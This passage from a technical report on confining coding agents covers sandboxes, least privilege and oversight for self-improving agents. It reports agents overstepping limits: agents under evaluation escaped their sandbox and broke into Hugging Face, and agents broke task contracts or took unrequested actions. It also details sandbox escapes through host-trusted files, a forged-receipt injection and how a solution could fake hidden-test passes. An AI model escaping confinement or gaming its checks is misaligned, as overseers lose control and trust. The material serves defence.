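The third is to block changes to the agent's configuration files and extensions, even those inside the workspace. Many harnesses support hooks, commands that run at certain moments, such as when the user submits a prompt. Hooks and the commands that start MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, and a harmful hook in a shared repository can affect everyone who clones the repository. NVIDIA would not let users approve such changes through the agent, so they would have to edit the files by hand.

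NVIDIA recommends, but doesn't require, a separate kernel and a block on reading files outside the workspace. Leaving those files readable is defensible as long as network access is blocked, because a script that reads a password can't send it anywhere. It becomes less defensible with each destination the user allows.

The rule about configuration files is an obstacle for self-improving agents because NVIDIA counts skills among the extensions to protect. An agent that learns by writing skills would have to wait for a person to install each one. A workable compromise is to let the agent write proposed skills to a folder that nothing loads from, and have a separate program test and install them. That program would also need protection, because an attacker who controlled it could control what the agent learns.

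### The defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's documentation. Codex starts with its sandbox on and network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The table's other Codex entries come from OpenAI's *Permissions* and its sandboxing guide.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first use | Off | On |
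| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders, once the sandbox is on | Project and temporary folders |
| Network | No addresses allowed at first; a person or a classifier usually decides on new ones | Off until the user enables it |
| Windows without a Linux layer | No sandbox | Sandbox available |
| When a command needs more | It may run again outside the sandbox, usually after approval | Codex asks the user |

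Someone who never changes a setting is better protected with Codex. But four of the five attempts on Codex at Pwn2Own in May succeeded, even though contestants had to get past its default sandbox.

When enabled, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The tools that read and edit files follow separate permission rules, and hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. To isolate all of these together, Anthropic advises running the whole of Claude Code in a container or in the company's separate sandbox program.

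Two other defaults could surprise a user who relies on the sandbox. Commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks those files. And if the sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. One setting makes it exit instead, another stops it from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox, and organisations can enforce both.

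Claude Code's network approvals are also looser than NVIDIA recommends, because a simple "yes" allows access to an address for the rest of the session, whereas NVIDIA wants users to approve every exception separately. A newer mechanism in auto mode is closer to NVIDIA's advice. Claude lists the addresses each command needs, a classifier reviews them together with the command, and access ends when the command finishes.

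Anthropic built the sandbox partly to reduce approval prompts, since the user can let sandboxed commands run without them. Sandboxing slows commands only slightly. Commey found that Seatbelt rules on a Mac added 4.0 milliseconds to a trivial command and 5.1 milliseconds to a git status check. At the higher figure, a benchmark run with 10,000 commands would take 51 seconds longer.

### When the sandbox itself has a flaw

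A sandbox is software and can have flaws. CVE-2024-21626 (Leaky Vessels) was a flaw in runc, a program that many systems use to start containers. Rashidi explains that runc left open a reference to a folder on the host, through which a specially built container could reach the host's files. The maintainers fixed the flaw long ago, and it had nothing to do with AI, but many agent sandboxes rely on runc. If the container had been running inside a microVM, an attacker would have escaped only into the microVM.

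A sandbox can also start too late, as Gemini CLI's did.

Capable agents can find such flaws themselves. Rashidi describes SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether models can escape containers that researchers have deliberately weakened, for example with wrong settings or known kernel flaws. The most capable models could find and use these weaknesses. Because the researchers had planted the flaws, the result is weak evidence about well-configured, up-to-date sandboxes, but it does mean that a careless setting is no longer safe just because nobody has noticed it.

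In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not intended this, and nobody had planted the flaws in the test environment. Prasakis cites the incident as an example of how hard it is to confine powerful agents. Developers of self-improving agents should take it seriously, because such an agent may spend weeks on benchmarks unsupervised, and a sandbox designed only to stop outsiders may not contain an agent that is trying to solve a task.

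### Files that carry a command out of the sandbox

An agent can also get around a sandbox without breaking it, if a program outside the sandbox trusts files that the agent writes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways past the boundaries of four products, and most of the seven work this way. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel are researchers at Pillar Security, which sells protection for developers' machines.

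| Product | How a command got past the boundary | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The editor's Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had altered | Fixed |
| Cursor | The git extension accepted a repository folder with an unusual name | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor ran a hook from the project's settings | Fixed |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Docker's background service carried out work forbidden to the agent | Fixed |
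| Codex | A permitted git command had harmful options | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had written | Downgraded by Google |
| Antigravity | Seatbelt rules allowed everything that they didn't specifically forbid | Downgraded by Google |

In the Python example, an editor looks for interpreters in the project folder to offer to the developer, and it runs each one to check its version. If the agent has altered an interpreter, the editor runs the altered program with the developer's full permissions. This can happen even when the sandbox works as designed, because the agent has written only to its own workspace.

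The Docker flaw depended on a background service rather than a file. Docker, a program for running containers, has a service that can reach much of the host. An agent that can send requests to this service can have it do work that the agent's sandbox forbids. The same could happen with other background services on a developer's machine, such as build tools and databases.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent's blast radius includes "everything the agent can write that the host later trusts". Pillar has a commercial interest in that conclusion because its product monitors such handovers from agent to host, but five of the seven flaws led to fixes.

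Google downgraded the two reports it received because it considers the attacks difficult, since the victim must trust a repository with planted text or fall for another deception. That does make an attack less likely, but developers often open unfamiliar repositories, so it is a weak reason to leave the flaws unfixed. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors released patches. This is probably a count of products, since Google makes two of the four.

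Pillar recommends sandboxes that block everything not explicitly allowed, and required approval whenever an agent creates something that the host will run. Claude Code's sandbox already blocks changes to editor settings, hooks and git's configuration, even inside the project folder. But a denylist like this protects only what it covers. The list in Anthropic's documentation doesn't mention Python interpreters, so a developer whose editor runs them automatically may still be exposed.

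### SideKernel

Some developers avoid sandboxes because they are inconvenient. Prasakis surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox and 35 had never used one, mostly because they had never considered it. Among the 33 who had used one, the most common complaints were about network connections, sharing files, and setting up their tools again.

The survey was small and informal. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects real adoption to be lower. But seven of the people who had "never" used a sandbox said their agent's built-in one was enough. Counting them as users raises the share to 49%, although those who used Claude Code had a working sandbox only if they had turned it on.

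Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to address the complaints. One command opens a new microVM with Claude Code installed and the current project folder shared. In 23 tests of convenience, such as whether pasted images and network connections work, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19. Three other microVM products each passed 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, and none of the tests measures security.

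If the agent can't break out of the microVM, SideKernel protects the home folder and the host's kernel better than Seatbelt rules would. But nobody has formally reviewed its security, and some of its conveniences are risky. The network stays open until the user switches it off, and the user can't limit access to chosen addresses. Any service the agent starts inside the microVM automatically becomes available on the host. The user can also save a microVM's state for later sessions, which would preserve anything an attacker had changed.

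SideKernel also doesn't solve the problem that Pillar found. It shares the project folder in both directions, so an editor on the Mac could still run a file that the agent altered inside the microVM. To avoid this, a developer would have to run the editor and other tools in the microVM too, or check the agent's changes before opening them on the Mac.

### Checking the file instead of its name

Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), addresses the handover problem more directly. Commey argues that many flaws in coding agents have the same cause, which is that a check approves a name and a later step acts on a different object. The misleading links in GhostApproval are one example. ZTAC uses what Commey calls object-bound confinement, and handles a request to read a file like this:

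1. The agent runs in a Seatbelt sandbox where it can't read the project, use the network or start programs. It can only send requests to a broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox.
2. The broker follows any links to find the actual file.
3. It applies its rules to that file. It can allow the request, refuse it or hold it for a person, who sees the file's real name.
4. It opens the file and checks that it is still the one it found earlier.

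An approval covers one use of one object and expires after ten minutes. When the agent asks to run a program, the broker starts it in another sandbox with rules at least as strict. The rules also protect files that other tools might run later, such as editor tasks and Python interpreters.

Commey used 74 scripted attacks to compare ZTAC with two simpler designs, an allowlist alone and an allowlist with a command sandbox like those in current products. This evidence is unusually useful because Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare different kinds of confinement on a shared set of tests. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

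| Type of attack | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or changing files | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Leaving a file for another tool to run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Using the network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Forging requests or misusing approvals | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 |

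The command sandbox stopped only ten more attacks than the allowlist alone did. It didn't restrict the agent's own process, so attacks through that process still worked. It also didn't stop any of the eight attacks that left a file for another tool.

These figures make an ordinary sandbox look worse than it is. Commey chose many of the attacks because they get around known defences, so they don't represent what a developer is likely to meet. Eleven of the attacks target signed requests and approvals, which are features of ZTAC that the simpler designs lack. The command sandbox still failed against 45 of the other 63. But it stopped scripts that tried to write outside the workspace or open a network connection, which is how a typical thief would steal keys.

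Commey also recreated the mechanisms of ten published flaws, including GhostApproval and several of Pillar's. The command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for a person to review. Across the whole test, it held 14 attacks for review, so part of its success depends on a reviewer who pays attention.

ZTAC makes the agent less useful. In tests under ZTAC, 43 of 46 single operations succeeded, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows did. Programs started under ZTAC can't start other programs, which many build tools need to do. Starting Python took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. Commey tested ZTAC on one small project on a Mac, without a real agent, so a normal codebase might cause more failures.

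While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC. Seven of them involved confusing names with objects, the problem ZTAC was supposed to prevent. In one, after a person approved access to a harmless file, the agent could redirect that file's name to a secret file before using the approval. Commey fixed all eight, but other developers who build such a broker will probably make similar mistakes.

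In both attacks that succeeded against ZTAC, the agent disguised a secret and sent it to an address that the rules allowed. Preventing this would require tracking where the secret's contents go, or never giving one agent both the secret and a way to send it out.

ZTAC also can't detect harmful changes in code that the developer intends to run, such as a test or build script that the agent has changed. Only a review can show whether such a change is harmful. The next version of a self-improving agent's harness is code of this kind, so the program that starts it must run it in a fresh sandbox with limits that the old version could not change.

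## What does least privilege add to a sandbox?

A process can misuse its permissions without leaving its sandbox. If a coding agent is allowed to publish packages, for example, planted text can lead it to publish a harmful one. Least privilege reduces this danger by giving each component only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) credits a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder with this idea and with complete mediation, the rule that a system should check every access and not rely on an earlier check.

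*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per payment. A sandbox that lets the agent connect to the payment service will also let a $500 charge through, because it controls connections and not amounts. A program that compares each charge with the limit would block the $500 charge but couldn't contain malware, so the agent needs both the program and the sandbox.

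### A key sent to the wrong address

Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, had a flaw that exposed developers' API keys without a sandbox escape. The product keeps the keys on the host, so an attacker who takes over the agent finds none inside the microVM. The agent sends its requests with a placeholder, and a host program that relays network traffic, called a proxy, replaces the placeholder with the real key, as Faisal explains in *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026).

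The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that often come from third parties. Peyton Kennedy, who discovered it, writes in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* that an attacker needed only one honest approval. The theft worked like this:

1. The developer approves a kit, and Docker records which addresses may receive the key.
2. An attacker who controls the kit publishes an update with a different address.
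3. On the next run, Docker checks that the developer has approved the service, such as GitHub, but doesn't compare the new address with the recorded ones.
4. The proxy adds the real key to the request and sends it to the attacker.

The developer saw no new prompt. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key, so the theft looked like normal traffic.

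The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. Endor Labs rated its severity at 8.2 out of 10. Kennedy demonstrated the theft with a test key, and PCQuest notes that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation.

Docker had recorded the right addresses, but the proxy didn't enforce them on later runs, so stricter rules would not have helped. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that the fixed version does enforce them, and that it treats an approval with no recorded address as missing. A gap in the records now leads to a refusal.

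Rashidi finds the same defect, authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever", across much of the research on coding agents. A safer approval would cover one version of a kit and one set of addresses, and the developer would have to approve again if either changed.

### Narrow keys, and a proxy that holds them

Limits built into a key still apply after someone steals it. An agent that repairs one project's tests might need only a token that lasts an hour and can read that project's repository and write to one branch. A key for a paid service can have a spending limit. PCQuest recommends narrowly scoped keys and warns that a leak does more damage when developers reuse one key across several projects.

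Short-lived credentials help mainly against attackers who are slow to use what they steal. They would have stopped the Miasma attackers, who waited weeks to use their stolen credential, but TeamPCP needed only hours, and an automated attack can be much faster. A short lifetime also achieves little if the compromised process can request a new credential whenever the old one expires.

Keeping the key outside the sandbox, as NVIDIA recommends, stops an attacker from copying it but not from using it. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”*, a Japanese article based on Docker's account, gives the example of SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines. Code in the sandbox can't read the SSH key, but it can log in through a program on the host for as long as the sandbox runs. Network rules limit which machines the code can reach. A misled agent could still push harmful code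 to a repository it has permission to change, so the rules should also cover what each request does.

Those rules have to cover every kind of connection. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in Docker Sandboxes, where the list of permitted addresses applied to web traffic but not to DNS look-ups, which can carry hidden data.

Separate accounts limit what one task can do to another. NVIDIA advises running the editor, and everything it starts, under its own user account where possible. It also recommends managing how long each sandbox lasts, so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it.

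Shared storage can undo this separation. By default, supported agents in Docker Sandboxes share a skills folder that all of them can change. If a skill is altered in one sandbox, other sandboxes can load the altered version, and Docker warns that all the sandboxes sharing the folder have to trust each other. With a self-improving agent, a skill altered during a harmless practice task could later affect a task with access to customers' code. Users can turn off the shared folder when they create a sandbox.

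### Permissions that end with the subtask

A narrow permission can still outlast the reason for granting it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools and withdraws temporary permissions. In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to another:

1. A contract for the task lists the files and tests available at the start, the files the agent may request and the files it may never touch.
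2. The agent requests the other file. PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and the permitted actions.
3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
4. PORTICO runs the relevant tests. When they pass, it cancels the handle.
5. If the agent tries to use the handle again, PORTICO refuses.

The model can't extend a permission by claiming to have more work, because PORTICO responds only to trusted events, such as a test run it started itself or a decision by an authenticated user.

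Santos-Grueiro tested the effect of withdrawal by comparing PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions but never cancelled them. Both versions completed all ten tasks. When the agent later tried to reread the file, PORTICO refused all ten times, while the other version always allowed it. In six more cases, a model tried to use an old handle to change a file, alter git data or open a network connection. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them. These tests confirm that withdrawal works as designed, but they don't show how often a real attack would depend on a leftover permission.

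Another experiment placed tempting but forbidden resources near the task in 17 scenarios. An agent with full access broke the contract in every run. It did so in 82% of runs with a fixed allowlist, 86% with an ordinary sandbox, and none with PORTICO. The same contract defined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation, so the result mostly shows that PORTICO enforced its own rules. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, the agent never broke the contract under any setup, including full access.

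PORTICO also made the agent less successful. In one set of coding tasks, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO, compared with 180 with the allowlist or the sandbox. When the agent couldn't request anything beyond its initial permissions, only 21% of runs succeeded, so a workable system needs to let it request more. In additional tests on real projects, the agent completed 31 of 42 tasks with PORTICO and all 42 with the version that never withdrew permissions. Some contracts ended a permission too early, and sometimes the model didn't request a new one. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write.

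Revoking an agent's access to a file stops further edits, but anything the model has already read stays in its context. A team should therefore be more cautious about letting an agent read a secret than about letting it change a file for ten minutes.

### A policy check before each tool call

The Open Agent Passport (OAP) gives each agent a passport, a signed record of what it may do and within which limits. Before a tool runs, a hook in the harness sends the request to a program that checks the tool's name and input values against the rules. No language model takes part in the decision, so the same request always gets the same result. The program blocks the request if the passport has expired or no policy exists, and it signs a record of every decision.

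In a public game, people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. Under a strict policy, none of 879 did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

The drop is weaker evidence for OAP than it seems, because OAP was running in both cases. The permissive policy allowed payments to anyone, while the strict one stopped fraudulent payments by forbidding all payments. The result shows that the enforcement held against people with a financial reason to break it, but not that a policy can block fraudulent payments while allowing legitimate ones. Participants also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops OAP.

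A later experiment in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) is much more informative. It replayed 4,371 attacks from the game against 14 models, with and without the check. The table covers the levels where the policy allowed payments to some recipients but not others.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
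| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The check stopped the forbidden payments without blocking permitted ones. Only about 0.18% of runs ended in a forbidden payment without it, so the remaining risk it removed was small. The check is still valuable when an agent makes thousands of payments or a single mistake is expensive.

The 140 failures came from just 24 of 790 game sessions, and two sessions produced half of them. Because runs from the same session resemble each other, Uchibeke bases the uncertainty on sessions. With no failures in 790 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about

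3 / 790 ≈ 0.38%.

The most successful attack used a forged receipt, a message that imitated the output of the agent's own tool for verifying recipients, much as the forged maintainer's comment imitated trusted data from GitHub. It worked on seven of the 14 models but never got past the check, which was based on the actual recipient rather than the conversation.

Uchibeke limits the claim to payments, and the result probably doesn't carry over to shell commands. A rule can check a payment's recipient and amount, but the effects of a shell command are much harder to predict. OAP is better suited to narrow actions such as merging a change or publishing a release, for which it has ready-made rules. It judges each call separately, so a series of small permitted payments could exceed the total the policy's author intended.

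OAP assumes that the harness always calls the hook, that the checking program works correctly and that the signing keys are safe. The first assumption fails if a self-improving agent can remove the hook from its own harness. A safer design puts the check in the service that holds the credentials, so a harness that skips the check gets no access.

NVIDIA's *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* describes a similar approach in NemoClaw, the company's software for running agents securely. NemoClaw fixes the file restrictions when it creates the sandbox and verifies the agent's configuration by its hash. NVIDIA says that even an agent misled by planted text can't loosen its own policy, but this is a vendor's description, not a test result.

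### When the policy is wrong

A policy can contain mistakes, and an enforcer will apply them. Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO with faulty contracts. A contract that was too narrow blocked legitimate work, and one that was too broad gave the agent more access at the start. PORTICO enforced a wrongly granted permission like any other.

People usually notice when a policy is too narrow, because the agent stops working, but a policy that is too broad causes no error message and can remain in place for years. Before using a policy, a team should test it with requests that must fail as well as requests that must succeed, and a second person should review every change.

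Even a correct policy can permit actions that nobody wanted. The 17.1% rate of unrequested actions that Rashidi cites comes from a test in which researchers had removed the sentence telling Claude Code what it was authorized to do. With that sentence in the prompt, the rate was 0.0%. The agent's permissions allowed the extra actions in both cases. Stating the scope in the prompt is therefore worthwhile, but it offers no protection if planted text causes the model to ignore it.

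### A self-improvement loop with four identities

Separate permissions are especially useful when an agent helps to build its successor. In this invented example, a company has a coding agent that rewrites its own harness. In each round the agent proposes a change, the company tests and scores the new version, and from time to time it releases the best version to customers. The company could run all of this under one account, but it divides the work among four:

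1. The proposer runs the agent. It reads the current harness and the transcripts of practice tasks, and saves proposed changes in a folder from which nothing runs.
2. The tester runs the proposed version on benchmark tasks in a fresh sandbox. It receives the task descriptions but not the hidden tests, and saves the agent's solutions.
3. The scorer applies the hidden tests to those solutions in a disposable sandbox without keys, and records the results.
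4. The releaser holds the key that signs releases. It copies a version that has both a score and a person's approval into a package, without running any of its code.

The proposer and the tester reach the language model through a proxy with a spending limit. The table shows what an attacker gains by taking over each account.

| Compromised account | Can read | Can change | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
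| Proposer | The harness and practice transcripts | Proposed changes | Nothing |
| Tester | One proposed version and the task descriptions | Solutions | Nothing |
| Scorer | Solutions and hidden tests | Scores | Nothing |
| Releaser | Approved versions | Packages, before signing them | Anything, to every customer |
| One account for everything | All of the above | All of the above, and the policy and benchmarks | Anything, to every customer |

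An attacker who controlled the releaser could do customers as much harm as one who controlled the single account. But the releaser runs no language model and none of the agent's code, so planted instructions alone can't make it publish anything, and the accounts that do handle outsiders' text don't have permission to publish.

An attacker can still send a harmful change through the normal steps. A good score offers little protection, because Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents scored better on the poisoned benchmark than the clean ones. A solution can also tamper with the hidden tests while they run to fake a pass. The person who approves releases is therefore an important part of the design.

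Suppose that 60% of harmful proposals score well enough to reach that person, who misses 20% of them. Each harmful proposal then has a 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 chance of release. If the attacker can try ten times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72.

When a reviewer finds a harmful proposal, the company should therefore stop the loop and look for the proposal's source. If it only rejects the proposal and carries on, the attacker can keep trying.

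The agent must not be able to change its policy, evaluator or benchmarks, or use the release key. If it could change the policy, it could give itself every other permission. If it could change the evaluator or the benchmarks, it could make a harmful version look like the best one, and with the release key it could skip the whole process. The company keeps all four under accounts that the agent never uses, and people change them through a separate review.

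Attaching these files to the agent's sandbox as read-only isn't enough. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes another flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which left a folder writable through a second path even though the user had attached it as read-only. In the example, the tester therefore gets only a copy of the task descriptions, and the scorer checks the originals against their recorded hashes before each round.

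### Records, review and rollback

In the example, each version has a provenance record that lists its parent, the language model that proposed the change, the score, the reviewer's name, and hashes of the code, benchmark and policy. Each account signs only its own part of the record, so the proposer can't forge a score. The releaser rejects any version with a missing signature or a hash that doesn't match.

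Customers can also use provenance records. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories: The 29 Million Secret Problem* describes s1ngularity, an attack in which attackers published malicious packages directly to npm without provenance. A customer who accepted only packages with provenance would have rejected those packages, but would still have accepted the Miasma packages that had valid records.

Logs of an agent's actions are also useful if they contain the right details. The Docker Sandboxes logs recorded a permitted connection but not the use of a key, which an investigator would have needed to see. Rashidi describes Agent-Sentry, which uses logs more actively by learning an agent's normal patterns of action and flagging departures from them. On two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful prompt injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs. A self-improving agent's normal behavior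 changes with every version, so Agent-Sentry would probably need frequent retraining, which an attacker might be able to influence.

A reviewer should see everything that changed between the last release and the proposed one, including prompts and stored skills. Asking for one decision per release should also reduce approval fatigue.

If a harmful change gets through anyway, the company needs a clean version to return to, stored where the agent can't alter it. Suppose version 12 of 80 contains a harmful skill. Its descendants may contain the skill too, while other branches of the archive may be clean. The company can use the parent entries in the provenance records to identify which versions to remove. It also has to delete the skills and transcripts those versions produced, or later versions could learn the same harmful behavior from them.

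Rashidi cites DeltaBox, which saves only the differences between an agent's states and restores an earlier one in a few milliseconds. But no rollback can retrieve a stolen key or remove a package from customers' computers. The company would still have to replace the key and publish a clean release.

### What it costs in speed and autonomy

The checks add little time. OAP's cloud service took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding network time, which would add about nine minutes to a run with 10,000 tool calls. Uchibeke's local version was slower, at 174 milliseconds, and would add 29 minutes.

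Human review takes much longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks, or roughly one every four hours. If a person had to approve every round and each approval took one working day, the reviews alone would take 16 weeks. Reviewing only the final version would add a day, but the reviewer would have to check 80 rounds of changes at once. Reviewing after every tenth round would add eight working days and limit each review to ten rounds of changes.

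The separation also removes information that helps an agent improve. The model that diagnoses failures in the Darwin Gödel Machine sees the hidden tests, but the proposer in the example doesn't. The company would have to spend time writing a separate set of good practice tasks with visible tests. It would also have to give up experiments in which the agent improves its own evaluator or its rule for selecting parents, which some researchers consider a promising direction.

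Small teams may find four accounts with separate keys and rules too much work to maintain. They could start by separating the release key from everything that runs the agent, since that alone prevents a compromised agent from publishing directly to customers.
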